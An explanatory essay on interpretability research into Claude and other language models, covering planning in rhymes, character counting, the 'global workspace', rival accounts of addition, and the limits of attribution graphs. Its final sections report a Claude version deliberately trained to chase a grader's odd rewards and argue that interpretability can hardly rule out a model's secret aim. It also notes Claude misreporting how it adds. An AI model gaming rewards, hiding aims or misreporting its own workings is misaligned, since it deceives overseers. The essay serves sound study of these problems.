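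The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line. They promoted "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

The researchers then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One attempt to produce "rabbit" gave "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents more than the word's spelling.

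These numbers are good evidence that Claude can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude sometimes improvises or because the replacement model lacked the right features.

The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a person secretly types Claude's poems. Someone writing them in another building would have no reason to mention a meadow when a researcher changed some of the model's activations.

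### Counting the characters in a line

A later study describes a mechanism in much more detail. Old emails and computer code often have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. A person can see when a line is running out of room, but a language model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't directly show how long the words are.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage about metals, with no line longer than 50 characters. The last line had reached 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit, because it would bring the line to only 46.

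The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and neighbouring ranges overlap, so the features' relative strengths give a fairly precise count. The activations for successive counts lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. A curve keeps neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line of the same overall size would, which makes it easier to tell 42 from 43.

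Attention then compares the current count with the width of earlier lines. It rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a particular distance, so the match is strongest when, for example, only a few characters remain. Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. When the researchers replaced the activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, they could change whether Claude broke the line.

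The researchers also used their explanation to find a way to fool Claude. Some of the attention mechanisms that normally pick out the previous line break also pick out the symbols "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to code. If the explanation was right, putting "@@" in the passage about metals should disrupt the count. It did, and Claude no longer predicted the line break properly. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly symbols used in code.

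Nobody looking at Claude's ordinary output would have thought of inserting "@@". A successful prediction like this is better evidence than an explanation that fits behaviour the researchers already knew about.

### Words a model is ready to say

Most of the mechanisms above don't appear in what the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and others at Anthropic, July 2026) looks for the part of a model's processing that the model can readily put into words.

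Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, here showing how much a small change in an activation would alter what the model goes on to write. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* that the researchers average this effect over many contexts to identify the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". They call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

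The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work unconsciously and makes a small amount of information available for many purposes at once, such as speaking and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic reports something similar in Claude. Once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what they describe as its higher-order cognitive functions.

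If most of a model's processing takes place outside the J-space, the model may be unable to report much of what it does. This may help to explain why Claude gave a false account of how it does addition, but that is only a guess, because the addition study used an older model and a different method.

Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an encouraging but limited outside check, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model. It also stresses that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

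### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues call the mechanisms they published success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say their share of about a quarter is hard to measure precisely, and that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. A reader who knows only the rabbit and addition examples could easily overestimate the method.

The replacement is also an imperfect copy. For Haiku, the largest version had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement by itself for a smaller language model with 18 layers, and its most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, which made matching harder than it would be on ordinary text.

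To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement's numbers match the original's exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other features but have no label and no known cause. Sometimes error nodes hide everything of interest. Claude refused a request for malicious software that was written in scrambled capital letters, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly everything in the graph over the scrambled words was an error node.

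Even when the corrected replacement produces the same numbers as the original, it may not compute them the same way. The researchers made the same changes to both and compared the effects, which were reasonably similar one layer later but differed more after further layers. This is why interventions that change Claude's own answers are the most convincing part of the work.

Another gap is that the graphs take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, and don't explain why it attends to them. For example, Claude correctly picked answer B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that features marking B as the correct answer led it to say "B", but not how it knew that 1945 was correct, which was what most needed explaining.

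Researchers have since worked on this problem. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention through pairs of interacting features and adds the results to the graphs. A more recent paper, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduces a method that traces the causes of attention in a single run of the original model. Because this method doesn't use a replacement model, it avoids the problem of an imperfect copy, but its account of a model still has to pass the same kind of causal test.

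Fuller explanations are also harder to understand. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They were able to use curves to reduce it for character counts because they already knew that the count ran from 1 to 150, but nobody has such a simple scale for sarcasm or tact.

### Readable features in a network that knows nothing

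Some of the readable features may not be evidence of anything the model learned, as Thomas Heap and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder, a simpler relative of Anthropic's replacement, learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time.

Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which can't write a sentence or add two numbers. They had another language model label each feature and tested how well the label predicted where the feature would be active. The features from the random models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

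Like the untrained Othello network, a language model with random weights preserves some information about its input. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "Texas" even though the model does nothing useful with that information.

The result seriously weakens the case for treating readable labels as proof of a mechanism. It matters much less for the Dallas experiment, because changing a feature in a random model would not make it answer "Sacramento". The random models' features also tended to respond to particular words, while trained models had more features for abstract ideas. The scores that Heap and colleagues used didn't capture that difference.

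### Two explanations of the same sums

Researchers can also agree that a mechanism is real but disagree about what it is. Two studies examined addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, older open models with six to seven billion weights, and described it very differently.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that these models, and two versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In their example, 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to other simple patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and together they usually favour the correct answer, here 158.

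Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models neither memorise every sum nor follow a single general method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a method much closer to a general one. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, like a spiral staircase. The height gives the number's rough size, and the position around the helix repeats at regular intervals. The models use several such circles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

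Models trained on ordinary text add numbers with the Clock method, which a small transformer also used for modular addition. The method places numbers on circles and adds their positions. To add 36 and 59 on a circle that repeats every 10, it adds six-tenths of a turn to nine-tenths. The result is one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. On a circle that repeats every 100, the sum ends at 95.

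Kantamneni and Tegmark also gave GPT-J a sum with a wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with ones calculated from the helix for the right number. This raised the score of the correct answer about 86% as much as inserting the real activations did. But they couldn't isolate the central step of the method they propose, in which the model combines two helices into a third.

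The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but a wave also describes it, because it is active at every tenth number. Ameisen and colleagues found signs of both descriptions in Claude. They also found features for answers that begin with 9 or 95, which don't fit the waves well. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

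GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit additions right. Its mistakes could come from a loose collection of rules or from a general method carried out with imprecise numbers, so accuracy alone doesn't show which it uses.

### When several explanations pass the test

The dispute about addition may be part of a more general problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two statements is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation.

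One way to work out whether exactly one of two statements is true is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues looked inside a tiny network and couldn't determine which method it used. Different parts of the network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, the same part could fit several logical descriptions, and several methods passed the standard causal tests. The same can presumably happen in Claude, where nobody can check every alternative.

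They suggest that people may not always need a unique explanation. An explanation that predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it may be enough for practical purposes. By that standard, the account of line breaks does well, because the researchers used it to work out where to put "@@". It could still be one of several good descriptions. That would matter to someone who wanted to know Claude's exact method, but it wouldn't mean the line break happened by chance.

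### Google DeepMind changes direction

In March 2025, the same month that Anthropic published its graphs, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Lewis Smith and colleagues had tested the autoencoders' features on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. An ordinary probe trained on the raw activations did better, including on types of request that it hadn't seen in training.

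The team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year it described a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. It would start from particular safety problems and measure whether a technique helped to solve them, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole models.

This counts against the idea that sparse features are the natural parts of a model, since a tool that found those parts should have been good at detecting harmful requests. But the test favoured probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones.

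The study of line breaks supports that reply. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They later realised they had trained their probes on quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned from the features what to look for, and could then study it with probes.

DeepMind's researchers have continued to work on the subject. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, describes a joint project by people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs. DeepMind's change of direction was a judgement about which research would be productive, and laboratories can reasonably disagree about that.

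### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A partial explanation can refute a claim that something never happens. If someone says a program writing one token at a time can't prepare for a later word, one well-tested couplet in which it does is enough to prove them wrong, even though the researchers failed to explain most of their other prompts.

Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that other researchers had deliberately trained to score well with an automated grader that rewarded odd things, such as following a poem with a second rhyme about having written it. The team found features related to what the grader rewarded active in every conversation, even when they were irrelevant. Suppressing these features cut the probability that Claude would add the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

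That was a success, but the researchers already knew that the model had this aim. Suppose they suspect with 10% probability that another model has a secret aim, and that their method would find such an aim a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they search and find nothing, the odds become

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.75}{1} \approx 0.083$$

which is a probability of 7.7%. The search has hardly reassured them. If the method found 95% of secret aims, the same result would bring the probability down to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but Lindsey and colleagues themselves say that finding no problem would justify only a very modest change of mind.

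Outsiders can now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with published weights, and says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Anyone can use the software to trace such a model's answer and try to change it by intervening. Anthropic has not published Claude's weights, so Claude's customers still depend on the company's own account of the rabbit and the addition.
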